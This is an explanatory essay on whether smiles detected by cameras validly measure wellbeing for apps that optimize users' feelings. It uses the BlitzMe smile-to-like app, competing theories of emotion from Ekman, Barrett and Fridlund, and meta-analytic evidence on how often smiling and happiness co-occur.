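# How Valid Facial Expression Is as a Measure of Wellbeing for Systems That Optimize Users' Feelings

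## Defining what is measured: facial movement, momentary feeling and wellbeing

Affect-optimizing systems are products that estimate how a person feels and choose what to show, say or play next to raise that estimate. Some estimate feelings from camera images of the user's face. Treating facial expression as a measure of wellbeing assumes both that faces display feelings and that a product that makes people feel good is doing them good. Psychologists have debated the first assumption since Charles Darwin wrote about it in 1872. The second, newer assumption belongs to research on wellbeing, which has its own measures.

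One example is BlitzMe, a social media app launched in 2024 and described by its developer in *BlitzMe* (Matsubara, 2024). The app shows funny videos and pictures in a vertical feed and has no like button. While the user watches, software on the phone checks the front camera's picture for a smile. When it detects one, the app shows an effect on the screen, records a like, and sends the person who posted the video a message: "User X smiled watching your content." The recommendation engine then uses the smiles to pick more videos for that user. Facial images never leave the phone, so the company's server receives a record of the smile but not the image. The beta version logged more than 150,000 of these records. Matsubara presents the app as a way to promote positive mood, and begins the case for it with research linking laughter to better health.

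A like earned this way packs four separate inferences into one database entry:

1. From pixels to facial movement. The pattern of light in the camera image means that the user smiled.
2. From movement to momentary feeling. The user smiled, so the user was amused or pleased.
3. From momentary feeling to wellbeing. The user enjoyed the video, so the user's life is going a little better.
4. From a valid measure to a safe target. Smiles go with wellbeing, so a system that seeks out more smiles will produce more wellbeing.

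Any of these can fail while the others hold. A detector may correctly identify every smile of someone who is only being polite. A viewer may sincerely enjoy watching videos late into the night while losing sleep they need before work. A smile count that once gave researchers some information about people's moods may stop doing so when software starts choosing videos for the smiles they produce. An accuracy figure for the smile detector therefore establishes very little, because it covers only the step from pixels to movement.

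### Facial movements and action units

BlitzMe detects smiles with ML Kit, a toolkit for mobile developers. Google's documentation lists two things that the toolkit can classify about a face: whether the eyes are open and whether the person is smiling. It gives a certainty value for each, and a value of 0.7 or more for smiling means that the person is probably smiling. This value measures confidence that a smile is present, not how broad the smile is or how happy the person is, so a wide grin in bad light could score below a faint smile in good light. The classifier works only on faces turned no more than 18 degrees to either side, so it may miss a viewer who laughs while looking round at a friend. Matsubara refers to ML Kit's "emotion recognition" functions, but by Google's description the toolkit detects smiles and does not classify emotions. BlitzMe makes the link to emotion itself when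 it records a smile as a like.

Psychologists can describe facial movement without interpreting it by using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS divides visible facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or a group of muscles. An ordinary smile involves AU12, the lip corner puller, in which the zygomaticus major, a muscle running from the cheekbone to the mouth, draws the corners of the lips up and back. Some smiles add AU6, the cheek raiser, in which the outer part of the ring of muscle around the eye lifts the cheeks and bunches the skin beside the eyes. Human coders train for many weeks, then review video frame by frame, noting which units are present and how strong they are. A coder who writes "6+12" has recorded a smile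 with raised cheeks, often called a Duchenne smile after a nineteenth-century French neurologist, but has made no claim about why the person smiled.

That restraint is useful because the same units appear in the proposed expressions of several emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of what faces reveal about emotion, compares the configurations that researchers have proposed for each one. Every list includes AU6 and AU12 for happiness. But one proposal for pride also includes both, along with pressed lips and a raised head. A proposal for embarrassment combines AU12 with pressed lips and a lowered head, and contempt is AU12 plus a dimpled cheek, in one version on only one side of the face. A classifier whose only relevant output is "smiling" can't distinguish between these expressions.

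Barrett and colleagues distinguish "facial movement" from "facial expression", terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A facial movement is a muscle action described without interpretation. A facial expression is a movement that somebody has taken to express an inner state. Under their rule, a smile or scowl should be called only that until there is good evidence that it expresses happiness or anger.

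### Inferring a feeling from a movement

Psychologists call how a person feels at a given moment affect. Its dimensions include at least valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to stirred up. People have some affect whenever they are awake, even when they feel no emotion with a name, as they might while waiting for a bus in light rain. A product meant to make people feel better is meant to raise valence, but much emotion recognition software reports categories such as happiness or sadness, which is a more specific claim about what a person feels.

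Reasoning from a smile back to the feeling that supposedly caused it is a reverse inference. Barrett and colleagues write it as a conditional probability, p(happiness | smile): the chance that a person is happy, given that the person is smiling. It is easy to confuse with p(smile | happiness), the chance that a happy person smiles. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(happiness | smile) = p(smile | happiness) × p(happiness) ÷ p(smile)

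To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a viewer is happy in 30 of every 100 moments and smiles in 60% of the happy moments and 20% of the others. That gives 18 smiles from happy moments and 14 from other moments, so 56% of smiles occur when the viewer is happy. If the viewer instead smiles in only 5% of the other moments, that figure rises to 84%, even though the viewer smiles just as often when happy. In both cases, a smile counter misses the 12 happy moments without a smile.

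Barrett and colleagues hold that a reverse inference, from a facial movement to an emotion, is justified only if the movement strongly meets four criteria. Theories of emotion differ on whether they predict that it will, but the criteria do not depend on any one theory.

Reliability here means how regularly the movement accompanies the feeling, which is 60% in the invented example. This is closer to what doctors call the sensitivity of a test than to the meaning in most psychological testing, where a reliable measurement gives the same answer when repeated. Following a convention in the field, Barrett and colleagues count 70–90% as strong support for the claim that a movement expresses an emotion, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. The figure can mislead on its own. Someone who smiles all day will smile in nearly every happy moment, but an observer couldn't tell from the smile when that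 person is happy.

Specificity is the degree to which the movement occurs with that feeling and not with other states. These include emotions like embarrassment, but also things that are hardly emotions, such as greeting a neighbour or trying to win someone over. Poor specificity is why the first version of the example reached only 56%.

Generalizability is the extent to which a pattern holds across people, settings and methods. Most laboratory studies show people photographs or short film clips without context. A product's users may be on a train, in bed, at a desk or with other people, and may come from places where people smile on different occasions. A link between smiling and happiness that appeared only among students watching clips alone would be of limited use to BlitzMe.

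Validity is whether a measure captures what it claims to capture, in this case whether the smiling person is happy. A movement could pass the other three tests and still fail this one. If researchers label a clip "happiness" because it amuses them, and viewers everywhere smile at it, they have linked smiles to the clip but have not shown what the viewers felt. Barrett and colleagues would prefer to check this with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as bodily signals. But they conclude that no bodily or brain measure yet reliably distinguishes one emotion category from another, so most researchers rely on self-report. Some people have trouble putting their feelings into words (alexithymia), and people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it. Still, when a face score contradicts what a person says they feel, there is for now little firmer evidence that could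 support the score.

A system can assign a single emotion label with near certainty and still have no evidence that it has identified what the feeling meant to the person who had it. Emotion labels commonly come from annotators, who judge what other people seem to be feeling, and annotators disagree. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that adding annotators reduces some of this disagreement, but some remains because the example itself is ambiguous.

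### Three measures of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, and even a perfect reading of affect would cover only one moment of that life. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), written mainly for national statistics offices, divides people's own experience of their lives into three components. It distinguishes these from wellbeing in the broadest sense, which also includes income, health, safety and social connections.

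One component of wellbeing is affect, which in a survey means feelings over a stretch of time. The most accurate questions cover a short period, such as the past 24 hours, and some surveys pair them with a diary of what the person was doing. Another component is life evaluation, a considered judgement of one's life as a whole or of some part of it. The standard example is life satisfaction. The last is eudaimonia, from the Greek word for flourishing. It concerns functioning and purpose, such as whether people find what they do worthwhile, feel competent and free to direct their own lives, and have a sense of growth.

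A parent six weeks after the birth of a wanted child may sleep in two-hour stretches and be tired and on edge for much of the day. An hourly record of the parent's feelings might look dismal, yet the same parent might rate their satisfaction with life as a whole at nine out of ten and have no doubt that the work is worthwhile. All three reports can be honest and correct. A system that inferred wellbeing from this parent's face would rate it as very poor. If the system could also act on that rating, it would favour whatever raised the score by the next reading, perhaps another half hour of funny videos during a feed.

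Conversely, drug use can improve momentary feeling while reducing wellbeing. A person may feel intense pleasure for an hour after taking heroin while their health, their work and their own assessment of their life all get worse. A camera that registered the pleasure would have measured the feeling accurately.

Which component matters most is a philosophical question that better instruments will not settle. The OECD treats each as valuable in itself and recommends measuring all three where possible. A hedonist, who thinks wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, would be content to measure affect alone. But even a hedonist should hesitate to rely on a score from an app's camera, because the camera samples only the minutes when the app is open. It would record someone laughing at videos for forty minutes but miss the anxiety that then keeps them awake until three in the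 morning.

### Which systems optimize affect

A system counts as affect-optimizing if it estimates how the user feels and selects its outputs in a loop to improve that estimate. BlitzMe does both, since it uses smiles to choose what its feed shows. So does the "Emotional Algorithmic Feed" advertised on *Happi*'s App Store page, a social feed meant to learn what makes its user happy and show more of it. Alibaba's "smile to pay" does not qualify because it detects a smile without using it to estimate a feeling. A dashboard that shows a manager the apparent mood of a team has an estimate but no loop, unless someone starts adjusting the work to raise that estimate. Conventional feeds trained to maximize viewing time have a loop but don't estimate feelings. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Alan Cowen criticizes such feeds and proposes training algorithms to improve wellbeing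 instead, using people's expressions as evidence of how technology makes them feel.

In any such loop, the estimate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The loop tends to distort the proxy, and BlitzMe's design shows one way this can happen. Users can like a post only by smiling, and the notification names the person who smiled. A user who wants to encourage a friend therefore has a reason to smile on purpose at a dull video, just as people press like under dull photographs. The detector correctly registers that smile, but the smile is closer to a button press than to a sign of amusement.

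Many affect-optimizing systems have no camera. Inoshita lists text, speech, physiological signals and the rhythm of a conversation among the inputs from which current software infers emotion. Hume AI, the company for which Cowen wrote, sells separate models for the face, tone of voice, sounds such as sighs and laughs, and language, and the language model can run on text alone. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice interface with the words "Optimize for happiness" and describes it as learning from users' reactions. But according to the company's technical documentation, *About the Science*, the models' labels stand for how people tend to label a pattern of behaviour and "should not be treated as direct inferences of emotional experience." A developer who optimizes those labels as the measure of a user's happiness is making the inference that the documentation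 warns against.

For a chatbot that judges mood from wording, the step from signal to feeling needs evidence about words rather than smiles. The two later steps are the same as in BlitzMe. The developer still has to show that better moods during conversations go with a better life outside them, and that this stays true once the chatbot chooses its replies to improve the mood score.

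## Deciding what a facial movement can mean: three theories

BlitzMe records a smile as a like, assuming that people smile because something has pleased them. Psychologists disagree about this. Basic emotion theory holds that some emotions evolved with characteristic expressions shared by all humans, so a smile normally shows happiness. Constructionists think the brain assembles each instance of emotion from context and learned concepts, so they expect the expressions of any one emotion to vary. The behavioural ecology view treats a smile as a way of dealing with other people, which can be explained without reference to emotion. The theories therefore differ on what a face score, the number that software gives for someone's emotion from the face alone, would measure.

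Advocates of all three theories responded to one another in *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015), an online exchange run by the philosopher Andrea Scarantino. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defended a revised basic emotion theory, James Russell defended constructionism, and Alan Fridlund defended behavioural ecology.

### Ekman's prototypes and display rules

Paul Ekman, who co-developed FACS, gave basic emotion theory its best-known form. In his early model, each basic emotion has an inherited "affect program" that sends a set pattern of movements to the face. The pattern for anger lowers the brows and draws them together, raises the upper eyelids and tightens the lips, and individual angry faces vary around it. In 1972 Ekman listed six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed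 emotions*, find that theorists agree on at least five, the same list without surprise.

Ekman knew that people smile at strangers and for photographs without being happy. He explained this by display rules, a culture's norms about which expressions to show, hide or fake in which company. In 1980 he wrote that everyone who feels a given emotion and isn't trying to disguise it makes the same expression, whoever they are and wherever they come from. This is the version of the theory most favorable to a face score. If it is right, the score would measure the emotion itself, and most of its errors would come from situations in which people manage their expressions, which someone watching videos alone has little reason to do.

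The main evidence for display rules came from an experiment in which American and Japanese participants watched a disgusting film. The two groups made similar facial movements when watching in private but different ones in a social situation. Ekman concluded that the participants showed evolved expressions in private and followed their own culture's display rules in company. Russell objects, in the debate, that the researchers had not specified any rule in advance or shown independently that the Japanese participants followed one and the Americans did not. Their only evidence of a rule was the missing expression. The groups may have felt different emotions in company or paid attention to different things. Russell accepts that display rules exist (downcast eyes at funerals, smiles at parties) and objects only to invoking them after a prediction has failed.

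Ekman later made the problem worse. After Fridlund reported in 1991 that even expressions made in solitude are partly social, Ekman proposed in 1997 that people follow display rules when alone too. But Fridlund points out that the film experiment had relied on private faces being free of those rules. Basic emotion theorists also explain a missing expression by saying that the emotion was too weak to reach the face or that it blended with another. Russell knows of no version of the theory that predicts whether the eyebrows go up or down when someone is both frightened and angry.

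A developer could fall into the same habit. Suppose a user says a video was delightful but the camera recorded no smile. The user may have hidden the delight, felt it faintly, or felt something else as well. Unless the developer can predict when each of these will happen, no session could be evidence against the assumption that delighted users smile.

### The revision by Keltner, Cordaro and Cowen

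By 2015 Keltner and Cordaro no longer held that every emotion has its own facial expression. People can convey gratitude by a brief touch, but the studies the two reviewed found no distinct facial or vocal display for it. Awe is easy to recognize from the voice but probably not from the face. Several emotions share a smile and differ in the movements that accompany it. Pride adds a raised head and an expanded posture, embarrassment adds a lowered head and an averted gaze, and love adds long eye contact, a head tilted to one side and open hands. Cropping a picture to the face, as much software does before classifying it, removes a good part of what distinguishes these emotions.

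The revised theory covers about 20 emotions, eleven of them positive, including contentment, relief, interest and amusement. Keltner and Cordaro also drop the word "basic", because they can't see what a non-basic emotion would be. Cowen and Keltner (2021), in *Semantic Space Theory*, treat the number of emotions as an empirical question. For each channel, such as the face or the voice, they ask how many distinct patterns of response occur, which concepts describe them most precisely, and whether the patterns are separate or merge gradually. A face could then show a blend of amusement and embarrassment, which older software would have to reduce to a single label.

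For the six emotions on Ekman's list, Keltner and Cordaro still expect distinct facial movements, but only a weak link between those movements and feeling. They put the correlation between the predicted movements and self-reported emotion at .25 to .40, which means the movements account for about 6% to 16% of the variation in reports. They blame part of this weakness on method, since participants often report their feelings after a delay and laboratory clips rarely resemble the situations that cause real fear or anger. They attribute the rest to differences between people and contexts. So on the revised theory, a face score measures only part of a signal that also includes voice, gaze, posture and touch. They expect people to recognize emotions better when several of these are available, though they admit that the evidence for this is still limited.

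They also treat subjective experience as a non-essential feature of emotion, because people report feelings in retrospect, filter the reports through judgement, and use words that translate badly. Fridlund jokes that a study finding that happier people smile more would now need a footnote explaining that happy people don't have to feel happy. If someone can have an emotion without the feeling, an affect-optimizing system could detect the emotion correctly and still be wrong about how the user feels.

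### Constructed emotion and the Serena Williams photograph

Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose review supplied the four criteria for a reverse inference, proposed the theory of constructed emotion in 2006 and published its fullest version in 2017. The theory starts from the idea that the brain regulates the body. As van Heijst and colleagues summarize it, the brain senses the body's internal state and interprets it using concepts built from past experience, taking the surroundings into account. A person whose brain anticipates a bear and the unpleasant sensations of an attack may experience a pounding heart as fear. At the start of a race, the same person might experience it as excitement. In this theory, "fear" names a varied set of instances, and no facial movement has to be present in all or even most of them.

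*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) opens with a cropped photograph of a woman who appears to be screaming in terror, her brows furrowed, eyes pinched tight and mouth wide open. The full picture shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Software that scored valence from the cropped face could easily mislabel her emotion and also rate one of the happier moments of her tennis career as unpleasant.

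The photograph doesn't settle which theory is right. It shows that people misread a face cut out of its scene, which Keltner and Cordaro would also expect, since they want voice and posture included. The theories disagree about what context does. Barrett uses "typological" for the view that each emotion has its own diagnostic signals, which context can only adjust. On that view, a wrinkled nose means disgust by itself, though it may express anger on a body with balled fists. Barrett thinks the face has no emotional meaning by itself and that the meaning comes from the whole set of signals, much as the pronunciation of the written word "wind" depends on the sentence around it.

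If Barrett is right, a face score measures a movement, which annotators have labeled using their own concepts of emotion. More photographs of faces would not help, because they contain no emotional signature. A system might still learn which feelings tend to accompany one person's smiles in particular situations, but it would need information about those situations and an independent record of how the person felt.

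Russell's version of constructionism explains facial movements by the individual components of an emotion rather than by the emotion as a whole. Russell guesses that when someone meets a bear, their eyes widen because they are looking for an escape route, not necessarily because they feel afraid. In one laboratory study, participants who watched a horror clip reported fear but had no escape route to look for, and they rarely made the "fear face". This result fits Russell's guess but doesn't establish it. A stronger test would have people scan their surroundings without being afraid. Russell also thinks that much facial movement comes from speaking, looking and tasting, so a camera pointed at someone who is talking or eating will record many movements that have no emotional cause.

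Scarantino asked Russell whether happiness might at least be a probabilistic cause of smiling, as smoking is of cancer. Russell replied that researchers can use a correlation only as a clue to where to look. They would still have to establish that something about happiness causes smiles, then find out what it is and when it does so. Developers could perhaps ignore this if they only want to predict moods, but not if they want to improve moods by producing smiles. If smiles and happiness go together mainly because both are common among friends, a system that gets a lonely user to smile at a screen hasn't given them the company of friends and may not make them happier.

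### Fridlund's behavioural ecology view

Fridlund once worked within basic emotion theory, but he developed an alternative from the study of animal communication, where biologists explain a display by its effect on the animal that sees it. He considers a smile an "affiliative display" because it can make friendly contact more likely in a given situation. A threatening face is a warning that an attack may follow unless the other party changes course.

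Scarantino presented Fridlund with an objection from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. An animal that announces its next move is like a card player who shows their hand at the start of the game, so natural selection should favour concealment. Fridlund answered that a display is a non-binding offer or threat within a continuing negotiation, and that threatening is usually safer and takes less effort than fighting.

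What a face conveys then depends on the exchange it is part of. If Fridlund's wife comes in from outside and scowls when he asks about the weather, her scowl means that the weather is bad, though emotion recognition software would probably label it anger.

On this theory, a smile count would measure how often people signal friendliness to an audience. BlitzMe supplies the audience by notifying the person who posted a video of who smiled at it. Fridlund's view implies that users would smile more at a friend's video than at an equally funny one from a stranger, and less if the notifications stopped. The developer could test the second prediction by turning notifications off for some users. This would show how much of the count depends on the audience, but it would not settle the argument with Ekman, who could attribute any extra smiles to display rules.

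Scarantino also asked why anyone has to choose between feelings and intentions, since a face could show both happiness and readiness to be friendly. Keltner and Cordaro largely take this position and think that intentions and feelings usually go together. Fridlund rejects it because he knows of no scientific method for confirming whether happiness is present. Few people who study wellbeing would accept that standard, since it would rule out validating any measure of feeling, including self-report. But his claim about audiences doesn't depend on it, because a researcher can trust self-reports and still find that smiles vary more with who else is present than with how the person feels.

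Fridlund's theory has more difficulty explaining smiles made in private. He argues that people who are alone can still have others in mind, which is plausible when someone laughs at a message from a friend. But a theorist can explain any private smile afterward by assuming an imagined audience, just as Ekman could explain any missing smile by assuming a display rule. Testing the idea requires varying the audience, real or imagined, while the reported feeling stays the same.

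### Attempts to reconcile Ekman and Barrett

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, thinks Ekman and Barrett disagree less than they believe. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he writes that Ekman is arguing against the claim that facial expressions are purely social conventions, with no correlation across cultures, while Barrett is arguing against the claim that everyday concepts such as "anger" match innate behavioural programs one to one. Any correlation above zero refutes the first claim, and any correlation short of perfect refutes the second. The true correlation lies in between, so both camps can find support in studies of remote communities.

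Byrnes proposes a compromise in which humans share innate behaviours, such as laughing, vomiting and the Duchenne smile, but learn emotion concepts. The behaviours depend on cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the concepts are stored in the cortex. He compares this to anatomy, where everyone has the bump of muscle at the base of the thumb but not every language has a common word for it. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because learning a concept of grief may change how someone grieves, while learning the word for a muscle doesn't change the muscle.

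Even if Byrnes is right, an observer can infer little about the cause of a smile from the smile itself. Someone watching a video may smile briefly because they remember something pleasant from last week, and BlitzMe would attribute that smile to the video.

Barrett responded that Byrnes had caricatured the view she opposes and that she rejects weaker claims too, and Byrnes added a note to his post saying so. *Context Reconsidered* supports her, because the typological view it describes allows for variation around a prototype and the influence of context. Byrnes is fairly confident that Ekman does not hold the extreme view Barrett attacks, but unsure whether Barrett holds the one Ekman attacks. His argument rules out only correlations of exactly zero and exactly one, and a face score is not much use unless the correlation is high.

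Van Heijst and colleagues propose a similar division, in which basic emotion theory explains how emotions evolved and constructed emotion theory explains what causes feelings. They say that under both theories, emotions and feelings help an individual act in ways that aid survival and wellbeing. If they are right, a face might carry information about a bodily state but leave the person's experience of it uncertain.

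*The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, rejects the proposal. It argues that splitting emotion into objective physical states and subjective feelings misrepresents constructed emotion theory, and that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. Byrnes's split between innate behaviours and learned concepts seems open to much the same complaint. *Beyond Right and Wrong*, a follow-up by the proponents of the division, maintains that the theories address different questions but accepts that the two accounts of evolution are difficult to integrate.

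### Whether machine learning can settle the dispute

In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The software could only score the painting on categories that somebody had already chosen. Scientists had hoped that larger models and datasets would show which theory of emotion was right.

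Barrett and her co-authors argue in a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that this has not happened. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the paper, they examined machine learning studies from both the basic emotion and constructionist camps and found that the models reproduced the assumptions and examples the researchers had built in. If researchers train a classifier on scowling faces labelled "anger" and test it on more of the same, it can score 95% even if nobody has established that the people in the pictures were angry. A constructionist who gives a model varied scenes and lets it form its own groups also makes the results more likely to look varied.

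*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) reports a reanalysis of data from a study that had found a mapping between patterns of brain activity and average ratings of 34 emotion categories. The reanalysis made minimal assumptions about the structure of the data. It did not find the mapping, and patterns varied significantly between individuals. This shows that the original finding depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. It does not prove that the categories are absent from the brain, because an analysis with few assumptions can miss a weak pattern that a more directed one would find.

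Another review, *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, is more hopeful, as its title indicates. InternetUA reports that Barrett and her co-authors also see a way forward in testing the same varied data under different theories and including voice, words and context, so the disagreement may be narrower than it seems.

Extra signals can also mislead. The same report describes the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze meant guilt. Keltner and Cordaro list the same two cues as signs of embarrassment. Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped halt her execution in 2022. An appeals court refused to overturn the verdict in 2026.

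### How each theory treats three cases

| | A smile made alone | A polite smile | Happiness without a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekman's basic emotion theory | The best evidence of happiness, since the person has nobody to hide it from | A display rule at work, perhaps covering another feeling | The person suppressed the smile, or the happiness was too weak or mixed |
| The revised theory | Weak evidence of one of several positive emotions | A friendly intention, which often but not always comes with a matching feeling | Expected at times, because expression varies by person and context and may use voice, touch or posture |
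| Constructed emotion | Could mean many things, depending on the person and situation | A smile whose meaning in that setting is politeness | An ordinary instance of a varied category |
| Behavioural ecology | A move toward somebody the person has in mind | A typical smile, doing what smiles do | No puzzle, since smiles depend on the social situation |

None of the three theories treats a polite smile as good evidence of happiness, so all three imply that a detector is wrong to count polite smiles as enjoyment. The theories disagree about when people smile if they are very happy and have no reason to hide it. Ekman's 1980 statement implies that such people will smile whether or not anyone is there, while Fridlund and Russell expect them to smile only when there is someone to smile at.

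## Testing whether happy people smile and smiling people are happy

Researchers can measure how often smiles and happiness coincide without knowing which of the three theories correctly explains why people smile. In most experiments, they try to make participants happy and then observe their faces, which lets them estimate the probability that a happy person smiles, p(smile | happy). A developer whose app detects smiles needs to know the probability that a smiling person is happy, p(happy | smile).

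Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a viewer is happy 40% of the time and smiles in 35% of happy moments and 10% of other moments. Over 1,000 moments this gives:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Not happy | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The viewer is happy in 140 of the 200 moments with a smile, so a smile raises the chance that the viewer is happy from 40% to 70%. But the viewer is also happy in 260 of the 800 moments without a smile, so a straight face lowers the chance only to 32.5%. A developer who treated smiles as likes would be right more often than not, but treating straight faces as dislikes would throw out many videos that the viewer enjoyed.

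If the viewer's rate of smiling when not happy rose to 20%, perhaps because they were watching with friends, the chance that they were happy when smiling would fall to 54%. An experiment that included only happy people would not detect this change.

The answer also depends on how often the viewer is happy. If a viewer with the original smiling habits is happy only 10% of the time, 1,000 moments include 35 smiles when the viewer is happy and 90 when they aren't, so 28% of the smiles come from happy moments. A smile is weaker evidence of happiness in someone who is rarely happy, and these are presumably the people a mood-improving product most needs to help.

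### How often people make the predicted face

In a typical experiment, researchers show participants a picture or film clip that should cause a particular emotion, ask them what they felt, and record their faces. The researchers then report either the correlation between the emotion and the facial movement or the proportion of emotional episodes in which participants made the predicted movement. Barrett and colleagues applied their criteria for a reverse inference to experiments like these on six emotions, including happiness.

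To assess reliability, or how consistently people make the expected facial movement when they feel an emotion, Barrett and colleagues used a statistical summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The average correlation was .32 and the average proportion was .19. By their convention, the correlation is weak evidence, meaning that people sometimes make the movement when they feel the emotion, but not most or even much of the time. No emotion in the summary had an average above .38, which is still weak. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy more often than chance.

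They list the specificity of these movements as "unknown" because most studies did not report how often participants made the movement without feeling the emotion. That rate rose from 10% to 20% in the invented example. Researchers therefore know much less about whether smiling people are happy than about whether happy people smile.

Durán and Fernández-Dols followed their summary with a fuller analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). In studies that used FACS to look for the full predicted expression, its average co-occurrence with the emotion was .13, or about one episode in eight. Counting partial expressions raised the average to .23. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the predicted expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. It also varied between samples,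 which suggests that it depends on circumstances the averages don't reflect.

### Amusement and other pleasant feelings

"Happiness" covers several feelings, and amusement shows on the face more often than the others. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and separated amusement from other pleasant feelings, mainly joy and sensory pleasure. Single jokes made 57% of participants smile on average. An unexpected amusing event made 90% smile or laugh, and an experimenter who clowned around made everyone show a Duchenne smile.

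Smiling correlates more strongly with amusement when researchers compare one person's reactions to different things than when they compare different people. Studies of whether people who found a film funnier also smiled more typically found correlations between .32 and .57. Seven studies that compared each person's own reactions to different jokes, cartoons or film scenes found correlations between .56 and .73. Differences in how readily people smile can lower the correlations between people but not those within one person. A reserved viewer may smile less at her favourite joke than a cheerful viewer does at one that bores him, and still smile most at the jokes she likes best.

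BlitzMe's developer needs the second kind of comparison, since the app must work out which funny videos a particular user enjoys. The evidence for using smiles in this narrow task is fairly good, and the link between smiling and amusement may hold even when people make some effort to hide their reactions. *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* describes experiments that measured electrical activity in the smile muscles. Funnier jokes produced more activity, and when participants tried to suppress their reactions, the little smiling that remained still correlated with how funny they found the joke. A phone camera might not pick up movements that small.

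The link is weaker for other pleasant feelings. Reisenzein and colleagues found two studies that compared people's ratings of pictures, from unpleasant to pleasant, with activity in the main smile muscle. The average within-person correlation was .04 for men and .36 for women in one study, and about .30 for both sexes together in the other. The correlation was .19 when participants imagined happy scenes. Someone reading a kind letter from an old friend may well be happier than someone watching something funny, but smile less.

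In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and describe a time they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Participants then picked the few seconds of each recording in which they thought they had shown the emotion most strongly. Software detected raised lip corners in 89% of the amusement clips but also, judging by the published rates, in roughly 70% of all clips. The researchers therefore tested which movements were more common with one emotion than across the whole set.

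Smiling stood out in this way for eight emotions, including amusement, elation and tenderness. Nine others, among them gratitude, hope and relief, went with different movements, such as raised eyebrows. For the remaining five, including admiration and awe, no movement stood out. The differences were small, and the software could code only ten movements well enough to include. Since the participants chose their most expressive seconds, an ordinary recording would probably contain fewer smiles. They also talked only about pleasant events, so the study didn't measure how often people smile during unpleasant ones.

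There is some evidence that smiles track valence more broadly. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* found that raised lip corners went with higher ratings of amusement and contentment, and with lower ratings of pain, disgust and embarrassment. That would help a developer who only wants to know whether a user feels good or bad, provided the user is alone.

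Ekman explains missing expressions by weak emotion or concealment, but Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that these account for most cases. Electrodes can register muscle activity too slight to see, yet studies that used them typically found lower correlations between emotion and expression. For most emotions other than amusement, the correlation stayed weak even when participants were alone and had nobody to hide their feelings from.

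### The dispute over the word "reliable"

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, used the numbers from Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analyses to reach the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology. They also argued that it would have been larger if the main analyses of happiness had included studies of amusement and studies that compare reactions within the same person.

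The complaint about within-person studies seems essentially right to me, since Reisenzein and colleagues consider within-person correlations the most informative measure of the link between feelings and facial expressions.

Leaving out amusement is easier to defend, because many theorists do not count it as a typical emotion. But Ekman counts it as a form of happiness, so a test of his theory should arguably include it.

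The two sides also mean different things by "reliable". Witkower and colleagues count the association as reliable if it is real and large by the standards of the field. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether the predicted expression regularly accompanies the emotion, so an expression that is absent from most episodes fails their test even if the effect is large for psychology.

The invented viewer shows how both sides can accept the same numbers. Across the 1,000 moments in the table, smiling and happiness correlate at .31, close to the average in the meta-analysis. The viewer smiles in 35% of happy moments, which is weak by Barrett and colleagues' convention. But 70% of the smiles occur in happy moments, which would count as strong by the same convention. These cut-offs, which Barrett and colleagues adapted from research on how people label photographs of faces, do not mark the point at which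 a signal becomes useful.

How strong the signal needs to be depends on the decision. If ten thousand people watch each of two videos, even a weak signal may show which one is funnier, because random errors tend to cancel out. The same signal is too weak to establish that a particular viewer is unhappy tonight. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction, as they would be if people smiled more at videos because friends had posted them.

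### Smiles during frustration

People also smile when they are frustrated. Hoque and Picard (2011) asked participants to recall frustrating situations and act out the feeling, and in 90% of these cases they did not smile. The researchers then caused real frustration. According to MIT News, participants filled out a detailed online form, pressed "submit" and found that their information was gone. This time 90% smiled, although they reported significant frustration, so an app that counted smiles as approval would have misread their reaction to the form.

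This was one deliberately annoying task, and some participants may have found it funny as well as frustrating. But it shows that p(smile | not happy), the figure missing from most studies, can be very high in a particular situation. A developer can't assume that a rate measured while people watched film clips also holds when the app crashes.

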